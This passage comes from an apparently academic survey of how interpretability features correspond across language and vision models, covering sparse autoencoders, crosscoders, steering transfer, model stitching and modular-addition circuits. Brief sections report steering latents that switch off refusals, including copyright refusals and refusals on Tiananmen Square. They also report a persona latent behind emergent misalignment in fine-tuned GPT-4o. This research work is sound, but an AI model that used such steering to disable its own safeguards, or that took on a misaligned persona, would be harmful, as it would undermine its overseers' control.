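Both scores are far above chance, so the pairing captures something common to the two models. But the distances agree only weakly, whereas Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks had correlations of around 0.9. If a feature's content depended on its distances from other features, most of these matched latents would have loosely similar contents at best, even though Lan and colleagues had already removed the pairs that looked worst.

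Results were mixed for groups of latents on one subject. The canonical correlation score was 0.83 for 24 pairs of emotion latents in two Pythia models, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. The score was 0.39 for 21 pairs of country latents in the first and second generations of Gemma, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, and this difference was not statistically significant.

The correlations also came from only 30,000 tokens of text for the Pythia models and 22,500 for Gemma. A latent active on 0.2% of tokens would be active about 45 times in the Gemma sample. Some pairs of rare latents may therefore correlate highly because of a few passages.

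### One dictionary for several models

Training one dictionary for all the models avoids the need to pair latents afterwards. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) does this for three vision models trained in different ways, DinoV2, SigLIP and ViT. At each training step, one randomly chosen model supplies the latent activations, and the dictionary is trained to reconstruct all three models' activations from them. Each model has its own encoder and its own set of directions, but latent 500 is meant to be the same latent in all three.

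More than 1,000 of the 6,144 latents were active about equally often in the three models. Since a latent could still be active on different images in each model, Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often each latent was active in all three models at the same place in the same image. This happened 50 to 80% of the time for roughly the 100 most important latents, and agreement declined steadily for less important ones. Some latents were active almost only in DinoV2, including ones for lines that converge towards a vanishing point.

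Thasarathan and colleagues also trained an ordinary dictionary on each model for comparison. Depending on the model, between 23% and 38% of the universal latents had a counterpart in the ordinary dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They conclude that universal training can find shared concepts that separate training misses. The low overlap only weakly supports this, because they do not report how well two ordinary dictionaries trained on the same vision model agree. In language models, retraining a dictionary on the same model can leave more than half of its latents without a match.

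Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary on four language models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Because these models tokenize text differently, an alignment procedure finds the points where all four token sequences have covered exactly the same text. At each of these points, training selects one set of active latents for all four models. It bases the selection on the combined activations of all four models half the time, and on those of one randomly chosen model the other half. The dictionary also has to reconstruct each model's activations from the latent activations of the others.

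The shared dictionary was almost as accurate as separate dictionaries. It explained 80.3% of the variance on average when each model selected latents by itself, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. Correlations between models were 1.8 times as high with the shared dictionary as with separate dictionaries that Ognev and colleagues matched afterwards. Among latents whose descriptions were clear enough to score, a description written for a shared latent worked about as well across the models as descriptions written for separate dictionaries.

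Testing one model at a time is important because, when all the models select latents together, they activate the same ones by construction, so their agreement is partly an artefact. An earlier method, SPARC, had higher correlations than SharedSAE under joint selection but lower ones when each model selected latents alone. Training also rewarded agreement between the models' encoders, so even the individual test does not show that the models would yield the same latents without that reward. It shows that a common set of latents can describe all four models almost as well as four separate sets, which is all that Ognev and colleagues claim.

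### Features exclusive to one model

The methods so far are designed to find what models have in common. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) looks for differences between models from separate developers. A standard crosscoder favours latents that help to rebuild both models' activations, so the paper introduces the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides its latents into three groups in advance. One group can rebuild only the first model's activations, another only the second's, and the largest can rebuild both. In the main version, 5% of the latents were reserved for single models.

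Researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from the American company Meta, with Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. One latent exclusive to Qwen represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally declined to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Boosting the latent produced an answer in line with the party's account, and suppressing it produced a more truthful one. A latent exclusive to Llama made its answers assert American superiority. In a second comparison, an open model from OpenAI had an exclusive latent that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers had not known about this difference beforehand.

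The three groups exist whatever the two models are like, so membership of an exclusive group proves little. Two identical copies of a model would also get exclusive latents. In artificial data with known features, the new crosscoder found more of the truly exclusive ones than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was small, but it usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore checked the real models in several ways:

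- **Do shared latents correspond?** They took a direction that made Llama sycophantic, found the shared latents closest to it, and combined the Qwen directions of those latents. Steering Qwen with the result made it sycophantic in much the same way.
- **Does an exclusive latent fail to transfer?** They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. Then they steered each model with its version of the latent's direction, and a language model rated how similar the effects were. The political latents received the highest possible score for exclusivity.
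- **Does the latent reappear?** The latent for party alignment appeared in all three runs with different random seeds. The latent for American exceptionalism appeared in two of the three.

The transfer test is the strongest of these checks because it does not depend on how the crosscoder sorted its latents. But when a transfer fails, the second model may have no corresponding direction, or the linear map may have missed it. The map can miss a rarely active feature because it is trained to reduce the average error over ordinary text, and such a feature contributes little to that average. When the latent for American exceptionalism went missing after a change of seed, the cause was the crosscoder, since neither Llama nor Qwen had changed between runs.

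Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method for finding candidates to test. They also distinguish an exclusive representation from an exclusive concept. Llama may have learned the party's positions without having a single direction that steers its answers towards them. In philosophical terms, their result concerns a vehicle and some of its effects, so Llama could still have the same content in another form, perhaps spread over several directions.

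### Small models and larger ones

Leask and colleagues enlarged only the dictionary, so they observed splitting without any change in the model. Finding out what happens to features when the model itself grows requires comparing models of different sizes, and their dictionaries usually differ as well.

Lan and colleagues made two comparisons of this kind, each within a single model family. They compared Pythia models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, which have 512 and 768 dimensions, and Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B, which have 2,304 and 3,584. In both cases, the middle layers of the smaller model most closely resembled the middle layers of the larger one. This is good evidence that some features of a small model have counterparts, arranged in a partly similar way, in a model several times its size.

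This does not establish how many latents have counterparts. The latents that dropped out included those for punctuation and those that shared a partner with another latent, and many of these may have had good counterparts. A latent without a close match may also have split into several narrower ones. The French latent's split into four gives a best correlation of only 0.49, and a latent with no counterpart could score just as low by resembling something else. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher could add up the activity of several latents in the larger model and check whether the sum reproduces the activity of the original. If the four narrow French latents together are active on exactly the tokens that activated the broad one, the feature has split. If no small group of latents comes close, it may be absent.

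Dictionary size complicates this test. Lan and colleagues used 16,384 latents for both Gemma models. If the larger model has more features, the same number of latents covers a smaller share of them, and a feature can seem to disappear because the dictionary had too few latents to include it. Giving the larger model more latents, however, allows more feature splitting. The instability of dictionaries also has no simple relationship with model size. In Paulo and Belrose's study, Llama 3 8B had less overlap than Pythia 160M, but its dictionary was much larger. With 16,384 latents per dictionary, Gerasimov and colleagues found more stable latents in Gemma 2 2B than in the much smaller GPT-2, at every layer they tested in both. A sound comparison would require training several dictionaries of several sizes on each model, and counting a feature as missing from the larger model only if it reappeared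 reliably in the smaller model's dictionaries.

These comparisons also do not test Fodor and Lepore's claim that neurons moved into a larger brain may lose their old function even if all the connections among them survive. Gemma 2 9B does not contain a copy of Gemma 2 2B, so it has no old dimensions whose function could have changed. Changing the size of a dictionary does not test the claim either, because it does not change the network's computation. A direct test would add units to a trained network, train the enlarged network further, and compare what the original features do before and after.

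### Which features the matching selects

Pairing latents by their activity selects pairs whose input sides agree, whatever the size of the models. Lan and colleagues made this selection stricter by also requiring the paired latents to share a keyword. Shared dictionaries have a similar bias, because a latent reduces the training error most when it is active on the same material in every model. Thasarathan and colleagues point out that universal training favours concepts that all the models represent well, while separate training does not.

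An atomist who ties content to inputs can accept correlated activity as the right criterion and treat a correlation near 1 as strong evidence of shared content. On any view that gives weight to effects, the same correlation is only part of the evidence needed. Two features that activate on the same inputs can still promote different outputs, for example if one promotes French words and the other an English translation. If these features were in different models, their correlation would be 1, and every method that matches features by activity would pair them.

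Conversely, suppose two models each have a latent that makes French words more likely, but French text activates it in one model and an English request for a translation activates it in the other. The two latents' activity is almost uncorrelated, so the same methods would not pair them despite their shared effect. The list of matches could therefore omit features that do the same thing, as well as include features that do different things. Jiralerspong and Bricken's transfer test does compare effects, but they used it to check latents that the crosscoder had already sorted. A study that starts from pairs with matching activity can measure how often their effects also match, but it cannot use those pairs to estimate how many features have the same effects in both models, because the sample leaves out those with different triggers.

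## Whether a matched feature has the same effects

Pairing latents by the text that activates them does not test whether they have the same effects, which are also part of their roles. To test that, researchers have to change a feature's activation and record what happens later in the model, or calculate the effect from the weights. Several teams have taken a direction from one model, translated it into another model's activation space and checked whether it changes the second model's behaviour in the same way.

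### Steering with a borrowed direction

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations, and ablation takes it out. If *v* is a direction of length 1 and α is the strength of the push, the two interventions replace the activation vector *h* with

$$h + \alpha v \qquad\text{and}\qquad h - (v\cdot h)\,v$$

If adding a French direction makes a model write French, the model's later layers respond to that direction, but the model may never activate it on its own. If removing the direction damages the model's predictions on French text, the model was using it there. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports both tests on two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Adding a language direction moved their output from English towards Chinese or Spanish, and removing it made both revert to English. The layers where steering worked best differed between the models.

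Both tests cover only the effects that someone measures. If a researcher steered the toy French-text feature and measured only the behaviour that the later feature A controls, they would report the same effects before and after fine-tuning, even though the links to B and C have changed.

Carrying a direction from model A to model B takes four steps:

1. Run the same text through both models and record their activations at one layer of each.
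2. Find the matrix *M* and offset *b* that bring *Mh* + *b* as close as possible to B's activations, where *h* is A's activation vector for the same text.
3. Multiply A's direction by *M* and rescale the result. The offset drops out, because a direction is a difference between two activation vectors.
4. Add the new direction to B's activations.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this for Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with maps fitted on ordinary web text. For each of 20 languages, they subtracted a model's average activation on English from its average activation on that language. They then steered the models on 163 prompts that did not ask for any particular language, and counted the responses in the target language. Without steering, the figure was never above 1%. Some of the results with steering were:

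| Target language | 2B, own direction | 2B, direction from 9B | 9B, own direction | 9B, direction from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |

The German direction keeps almost all of its effect when mapped from one model to the other, but the Czech direction works only within each model. Chen and colleagues found that directions for more common languages generally transferred better, which suggests that the failure may come from the map, which was fitted on mostly English text.

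The larger model's own French direction is a poor baseline for measuring transfer. It produced French only 9% of the time, while the smaller model's direction produced French in the larger model 69% of the time. Dividing the second figure by the first would give a transfer rate of more than 700%. The larger model's later layers can evidently turn a suitable direction into French, so the 9% figure reflects how the researchers derived or applied the model's own direction.

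Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, transferred features for French, dogs and capital letters between the same two models. They suppose that each model's activations are a projection of one universal space of features. A linear map between two models then exists if the same text activates the same features in both, at the same strength. This assumption only concerns which text activates a feature. It doesn't guarantee that later layers respond alike, so steering tests more than how well the map fits. Bello and colleagues note that *Activation space interventions can be transferred between large language models* (Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) relied mainly on a nonlinear map and had mixed or negative results with linear ones.

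Transfer also works between model families, though some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, steered three chat models towards happiness or fear, and a language model rated the responses from 0 to 10. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ratings were:

| Source of the direction | Happiness | Fear |
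|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 itself | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 7.7 | 8.4 |

However, they fitted each map on the same contrasting prompts that defined the emotion. If a linear map reproduces the target model's activations on every happy and sad prompt, it also reproduces the differences between them. The direction it carries over is then a mixture of those differences, and we would expect it to work even if the models shared little else. Huang and colleagues also report that a map fitted on one concept's texts worked for other concepts, which is better evidence.

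*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) avoids this problem by using maps fitted on 3,000 generic images. After mapping, emotion directions derived from text still steered the receiving model selectively, although their cosine similarity to that model's own directions was only 0.18 to 0.29. Steering can work despite this low similarity because, at a cosine of 0.2, moving 5 units along the mapped direction also moves 1 unit along the model's own direction. Two directions can therefore share the effect a researcher is testing for but differ in most other ways.

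Success rates also need to be compared with a baseline. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Agarwal, 2026) reports tests on 20 ordered pairs of models. Translated directions had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for the models' own directions and 65.7% for the baseline. The difference between translated and native directions was not statistically significant.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

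The direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that best produces it. Suppose that French text raises the first of two activations by 1 and doesn't affect the second, while a passage's length raises or lowers both by the same amount. The best detector subtracts the second activation from the first, along the direction (1, −1), to cancel the effect of length. The average difference between French and other text is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would also lower the second activation, which has nothing to do with French.

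Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between these two extremes in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They tested how well each direction detected truthfulness or positive sentiment and how strongly it steered the model, while holding its disturbance of unrelated text constant. The best detector was not the best steering direction in any of the six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness, it had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the average difference. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the average difference, but an intermediate direction steered better than both.

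Detectors and steering directions also have to be translated differently between models. Suppose model B is the same as model A except that its first activation is twice as large, so that A's state (*a*, *b*) becomes (2*a*, *b*). The steering direction (1, 1) then becomes (2, 1). A detector that adds A's two activations has to become (0.5, 1), because 0.5 × 2*a* + *b* = *a* + *b*. If we translated the detector like a steering direction, it would calculate 4*a* + *b* instead. Apart from overall scale, the two rules agree only when the map from A to B is a rotation.

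Sadeghi and Becker transferred both detector directions and average-difference directions between all their models, using the right rule for each. A transferred detector kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own detector. A transferred average difference kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own, and this share was lower than the detector's in 11 of 12 comparisons. Taken at face value, these results mean the models are more alike in when they represent a concept as present than in what follows from it.

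That conclusion is tentative. The target's detectors were nearly perfect, which compresses differences between them. On a scale that corrects for this, carried detectors kept 65 to 79% and led in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Nine comparisons were inconclusive by criteria the researchers had fixed in advance. The maps also predicted activations less well on the concept texts than on neutral text, so imperfect translation may explain some of the lost steering effect.

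In other cases, a steering direction can transfer between models better than a tool for describing their internal states. *VERS* (2026) describes a direction from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reduces expressions of doubt in its reasoning. When mapped into larger Qwen3 models, the direction shortened the reasoning of every one tested, up to 235 billion parameters, with the strength tuned separately for each. A tool that puts the small model's internal states into words worked much less well on the larger models. States rebuilt from its descriptions captured 33 to 39% of the variance in two larger models, compared with 63% in the original. These results are compatible because the tool has to capture most of a state, while the steering test needs only one direction.

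### Joined networks that use different information

Model stitching carries whole activation vectors instead of single directions. Researchers run an input through the first layers of network A, pass the result through a small trained layer called the stitch, and let the remaining layers of network B finish the computation:

$$\text{output} = B_{>\ell}\big(s(A_{\leq \ell}(x))\big)$$

Only the stitch *s* changes during training. If the joined network does about as well as B, researchers usually conclude that A and B represent similar information at that layer. Chen and colleagues ran a version of this test on language models. When they joined the first half of GPT-2 small to the second half of GPT-2 medium, the prediction error was 3.08, almost the same as for GPT-2 small alone (3.07) and higher than for GPT-2 medium (2.77). Joining Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B gave an error of 3.28, higher than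 for either model alone (2.52 for 2B and 2.36 for 9B).

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that a stitched network can perform well even when the two original networks represent different information. They trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale, then stitched the first into the second. The joined network classified colours with 100% accuracy wherever they placed the stitch. The patches contained no digits, so the first network could not have passed on any information about digits.

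Other combinations failed with an early stitch but worked with a later one:

| First part | Second part | Accuracy with an early stitch | Accuracy with a late stitch | Second network on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph classifier | Birdsong classifier | 15% | 88% | 78% |
| Clusters of random noise | Photograph classifier | 5% | 100% | 76% |

For the second row, Smith and colleagues replaced the first network with clusters of random vectors, one for each class, and fed these to the stitch. They also stitched a digit network to itself so that it labelled every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on.

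They think this happens because the states form well-separated clusters. Ten cluster centres in a space of several hundred dimensions are normally linearly independent, so a linear map can send them to any ten points. The stitch can learn to send the red cluster to where the second network's states for zeros lie. Stitching became less accurate as they blurred the clusters with noise.

The colour experiment resembles the mismatch Fodor and Lepore raised against two-factor theories, in which something has the role of "water" but refers to the number four. After stitching, the state for red has the later effects of a state for zero. If later effects alone fixed content, the state would now stand for zero. Most people would say it still stands for red and that the researchers have connected it to the wrong machinery.

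Steering transfer can be less vulnerable to this objection, depending on how researchers fit the map. Smith and colleagues trained their stitches on class labels, so a stitch could pair any class with any other. Chen and colleagues, like Sadeghi and Becker, fitted their maps to reproduce one model's activations from the other's on the same text, without labels for the concepts they later tested. Such a map can't pair colours with digits just to match a set of labels.

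Stitching can still pair different features that occur together. In another experiment, Smith and colleagues gave each digit its own background colour. They could stitch a network that relied on colour into one that relied on shape, and the result was more accurate than the shape network alone. If French and accented letters nearly always occur together in the text used to fit a map, the map could send one model's French feature to the other's feature for accents. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* traces the problem to differences in which input changes leave each network's state unchanged, which stitching does not check. For instance, changing the digit but keeping the background red does not affect a colour network's state.

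If a map fitted on neutral text successfully carries a direction from one model to another, the second model has a direction that roughly corresponds to the first model's on ordinary text, and its later layers turn that direction into the tested behaviour. This would be very unlikely if separately trained models had nothing in common. But different things may activate the direction in the second model, or the model may use it only when an experimenter intervenes. The direction may also have many other effects that the test doesn't measure.

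### Comparing many effects at once

Some evidence suggests that these other effects do differ. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait, such as a fondness for some animal, by training on unrelated text written by a model that has the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the trained model learns a steering direction from this text. Across ten traits, steering a model with its own direction for a trait improved prediction more reliably on text the same model had written than on text from another model. This suggests that a direction's effects on unrelated text are partly specific to its model, even when two models have directions for the same trait.

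Researchers can read many of a latent's effects from the weights without choosing a behaviour first. Liu and Deng compare a latent's encoder part with input words and its decoder part with output words. In the first layers of Llama 3.1 8B, they found that many latents read a coherent group of words but almost none promote one. The share that promote one rises to over half by the last layer, while the share that read one is negligible after the first third of the network. In Gemma 2, which uses the same vectors for input and output words, both shares start high, dip in the middle and rise again. Two latents at the same relative depth in Llama and Gemma may therefore differ in this analysis partly because the models' developers designed the word vectors differently.

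A list of the words a latent promotes also leaves out its effects on attention. Liu and Deng used the weights to pick out latents that should strongly influence attention in the next layer, then zeroed them one at a time. For latents that should change which positions a given position attends to, the effect on attention was typically 43 to 2,161 times that of a comparison latent, depending on the model and layer. For latents that should make later positions attend more to a given position, it was 9 to 37 times as large. Two matched latents could therefore promote the same words but have very different effects on attention.

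Chen and colleagues tried to capture both parts of a latent's role, when it activates and what it affects, in one measure. For each token, they multiplied the latent's activation by its direct effect on the score of the next word, then correlated these products between the original latent and its translated version. Latents for sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, carried over fairly consistently, while latents for subject matter tended to carry over either very well or very badly. The measure leaves out effects that work through later layers.

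Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, include those indirect effects. At a given layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations would change the final layer's state, averaged over many texts and positions. If *J* is the resulting matrix and *u* is the vector the model uses to score a word, then

$$v = J^\top u$$

is the direction at that layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word. Each word gets such a direction in every model, so researchers can compare how two models arrange the words by their causes.

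For language models from different families, the arrangements had an average CKA of 0.78 in late layers, after a correction that puts unrelated arrangements at about 0. The scoring vectors *u* alone gave 0.64, and randomising the layers in between while keeping those vectors gave 0.57. The trained layers therefore add to the agreement, but much of it comes from how the models score words at the end.

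Murphy and Brostow also measured how steering a model towards one word affects other words. Steering towards "dog", for example, should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to carry the directions for 300 other words from one model to the other. In late layers, the side effects of a carried direction on about 2,500 other words had a rank correlation of 0.72 with those of the receiving model's own direction. The best linear map reached 0.78, so a rotation achieves most of the correlation that any linear map can.

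Both figures compare two steering interventions on the same model. When each model was steered with its own directions, the side effects in one model had a correlation of only 0.44 to 0.45 with those in the other. This lower figure is closer to a comparison of roles. "Dog" directions from two models share their main effect because the method selects the direction that most promotes "dog", but their other effects agree only moderately.

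Vision models trained without labels aligned with other models in how they arranged their activations, but showed no clear agreement in effects. When compared by effects, their neighbour overlap was 0.140, lower than the 0.174 for networks with random layers. These models do not name objects, though, so the researchers had to attach a classifier and measure effects on that. The low overlap may be due more to the missing output than to a difference in how the models use what they represent.

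### Features that stay while their use changes

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) describe the clearest early case of a feature that survives fine-tuning while its use changes. They identified vectors in GPT-2 medium that promote toxic words when active, then trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected continuations until it produced much less toxic text. The vectors hardly changed and still promoted the same words. But small changes across the rest of the network had shifted the activations, so text that used to activate these vectors now did so much less.

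*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), studies broad misbehaviour in a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as bad advice in one field. The researchers applied the same sparse autoencoder to GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning. A latent that had responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters became more active on ordinary questions. Boosting it in the original model produced misbehaviour, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model reduced the misbehaviour.

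In both cases the feature's effects stayed roughly the same while what caused it to activate changed, as with the hypothetical refusal feature. A molecularist who counts only later effects would say the content was unchanged. This fits the second experiment, where the latent's effect in one version was a good guide to its effect in the other. A strict holist would say the content changed both times, but could still explain the successful prediction, because it requires only that the relevant effects stay similar.

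The persona latent is the hardest case for atomists because it raises the disjunction problem, in that its activity on an ordinary question would count as correct. It seems more illuminating to say that the latent still stands for a kind of character and is active where it should not be, since that helps explain why the model answers an ordinary question as such a character would. An atomist could say this by holding that only the original training fixes content, not the fine-tuning. The toxic vectors are easier for atomists. If they still respond to the same kind of text, but more weakly, an atomist can say that their content is the same and the model uses them less.

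The toy French-text feature shows the opposite pattern, since its inputs stay fixed while its effects change. The nearest real example is a latent from GPT-2 small that switches off an attention head by directing its attention to the first token, where there is usually nothing useful to read. Chen and colleagues transferred this latent to GPT-2 medium and found a head on which it had the same effect. They also found it activating attention in that model instead of switching it off, which they describe as somewhat mysterious.

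This is like keeping the link to A and gaining a link to C, so atomists, molecularists and holists would disagree about it as they do about the toy feature, provided that the same text activates the latent in both models. But the direction in GPT-2 medium comes from a fitted map, and the larger model may have no feature of its own that combines the two effects. The reversal could then be an artifact of the map rather than evidence about a feature that both models learned.

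## Small networks whose whole computation can be compared

Every transfer experiment in the previous section measured only some of a feature's effects. Nobody has measured a feature's total causal role in a large model, because large models have far too many possible inputs. Researchers can get much closer with small networks trained on arithmetic. A network that adds two numbers between 0 and 58 has only 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can run every one, record all the activations and often find a formula for what each part computes.

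### Two ways to add on a circle

In modular addition, numbers start again from 0 after reaching a fixed limit *p*, as hours do on a clock. With *p* = 12, 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on this task with *p* = 59. Many of the networks learned to place the numbers around a circle, with the number *a* at

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

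The frequency *k* is a whole number that sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie on the circle. With *k* = 1 and *p* = 12, the numbers are 30 degrees apart, as on a clock face. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

The Clock method, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described in a similar network, adds the two angles:

1. Place both numbers on the circle. On the 12-hour face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90.
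2. Multiply their coordinates to find the point at the sum of the angles, using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. The sum is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30.
3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct answer. The number at 30 degrees is 1.

Step 2 requires the network to multiply one input by the other, which attention can do. The Pizza method needs no such multiplication. It places the numbers on the circle in the same way and then takes the point halfway between them:

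$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

For 10 and 3, the midpoint is at 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, at half the angle of the answer. The network therefore doubles the midpoint's angle. If the midpoint is on the other side of the centre, at 195 degrees, doubling gives 390, which is again 30. Doubling requires only absolute values, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and a ReLU layer can easily compute those. The score for each answer is then

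$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor makes the score depend on how far apart the two numbers are:

| Sum on a 12-hour face | Clock score for the correct answer | Pizza score for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, whatever their sum, so the Pizza method can't add them. With *p* = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. Networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

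Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the methods apart. They compared a network with ordinary attention to one with attention fixed at a constant. The correct answer's score depended strongly on the distance between the inputs in the constant-attention network, but much less in the ordinary one. When they removed all but one of the constant-attention network's circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Its accuracy with one circle was 32.8%, and it failed at particular distances between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. When they trained networks with attention strengths between these two, the preferred method changed fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock as attention increased.

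Some networks solved the task by arranging the numbers along lines or more complicated curves instead of circles. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved it met a strict criterion for circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two to four layers.

### Whether the circles have the same content

Suppose that one network uses the Clock method, another uses the Pizza method, and both have a circle with the same frequency. The point for 10 is in the same place on both circles, and the same input produces it. The Clock network then multiplies this point's coordinates by those of the other number, while the Pizza network averages the two sets of coordinates. As with the toy French-text feature, the inputs are the same and the effects differ, but here we can write down all the effects.

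As with that feature, an atomist will say that the content is the same, and a strict role holist will say that it differs. A molecularist's answer depends on whether links to the next step or links to the final answer determine content. If links to the final answer do, the two points have the same content because they contribute to the same sums.

In the next step, the Clock network maps 10 + 3 and 0 + 1 to the same state, the point at 30 degrees. The Pizza network maps them to midpoints at the same angle but at different distances from the centre. The Clock state carries information only about the sum, while the Pizza midpoint also carries information about the difference. These intermediate states therefore differ on their input side as well, so even an atomist has a reason to give them different contents. The two networks could share the content of their first features but not of the features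 computed from them.

### One algorithm or two

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues that the networks all use one method rather than two, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it is 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it is 10, 23, 36 and so on, so it must be 10, the only number on both lists.

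A prime such as 59 can't be split up in this way, but the networks do something similar. Each neuron has a frequency and is active when the answer belongs to a certain group of regularly spaced numbers. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other groups, and the correct answer is where the groups overlap. When McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activity with fitted sine waves, the networks remained accurate across many training settings. They also found that the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of *p*, as their theory predicts.

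This account is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' findings, because Clock and Pizza could be different implementations of one abstract algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a search procedure that one programmer implements with a linked list and another with a queue.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock method does not occur in practice. They model the input to each neuron in the layer after attention as

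$$\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\psi)$$

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts. This contains no product of *a* and *b*, which the Clock method would require. If the two shifts are equal for every neuron, the neurons of one frequency jointly encode a disc of midpoints, as in the Pizza method. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons keep the two numbers' positions separate, and the states form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

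They downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published and found the same disc in both, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. In hundreds of newly trained networks, neurons in both designs were most active when the two inputs were close together, with nearly identical distributions. This is strong evidence that the two designs are alike at this stage. But Zhong and colleagues measured differences between their two networks' outputs, so part of the dispute is whether such differences amount to different algorithms.

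Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find the torus in networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. They count the disc and the torus as one family because the torus can be flattened into the disc. But flattening sends every opposite pair to the centre, which loses information that matters for addition. It also removes the order of the two numbers, which addition doesn't need. Even if no trained network uses the Clock method, some networks that solve the same task with circular features still combine them in different ways.

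### Features that vary with the seed

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a wider class of tasks based on mathematical groups. A group is a set of items with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The numbers from 0 to 58 form a group under modular addition. The 120 ways of reordering five objects also form a group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

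Their proposed algorithm represents each item as a matrix, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining items. If ρ(*a*) is the matrix for *a*, the network calculates ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) and gives each possible answer *c* the score

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when *c* is the correct answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the score is twice the Clock score.

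A group has a fixed list of basic matrix representations, and a network can use any selection of them that distinguishes the answers. Chughtai and colleagues treat these representations as the features. Because they knew the list in advance, they did not need to train a dictionary to check which features each network had learned, and so avoided the problem that dictionaries vary with the random seed.

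Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on the reorderings of five objects, changing only the random seed. Most learned two representations. Typically, one had a single dimension and recorded whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other had four dimensions. Some networks learned other representations instead or as well, but none learned the six-dimensional one. The researchers conclude that universality holds in a weak form, because the networks' solutions all come from one family, but not in a strong form, because the particular features vary.

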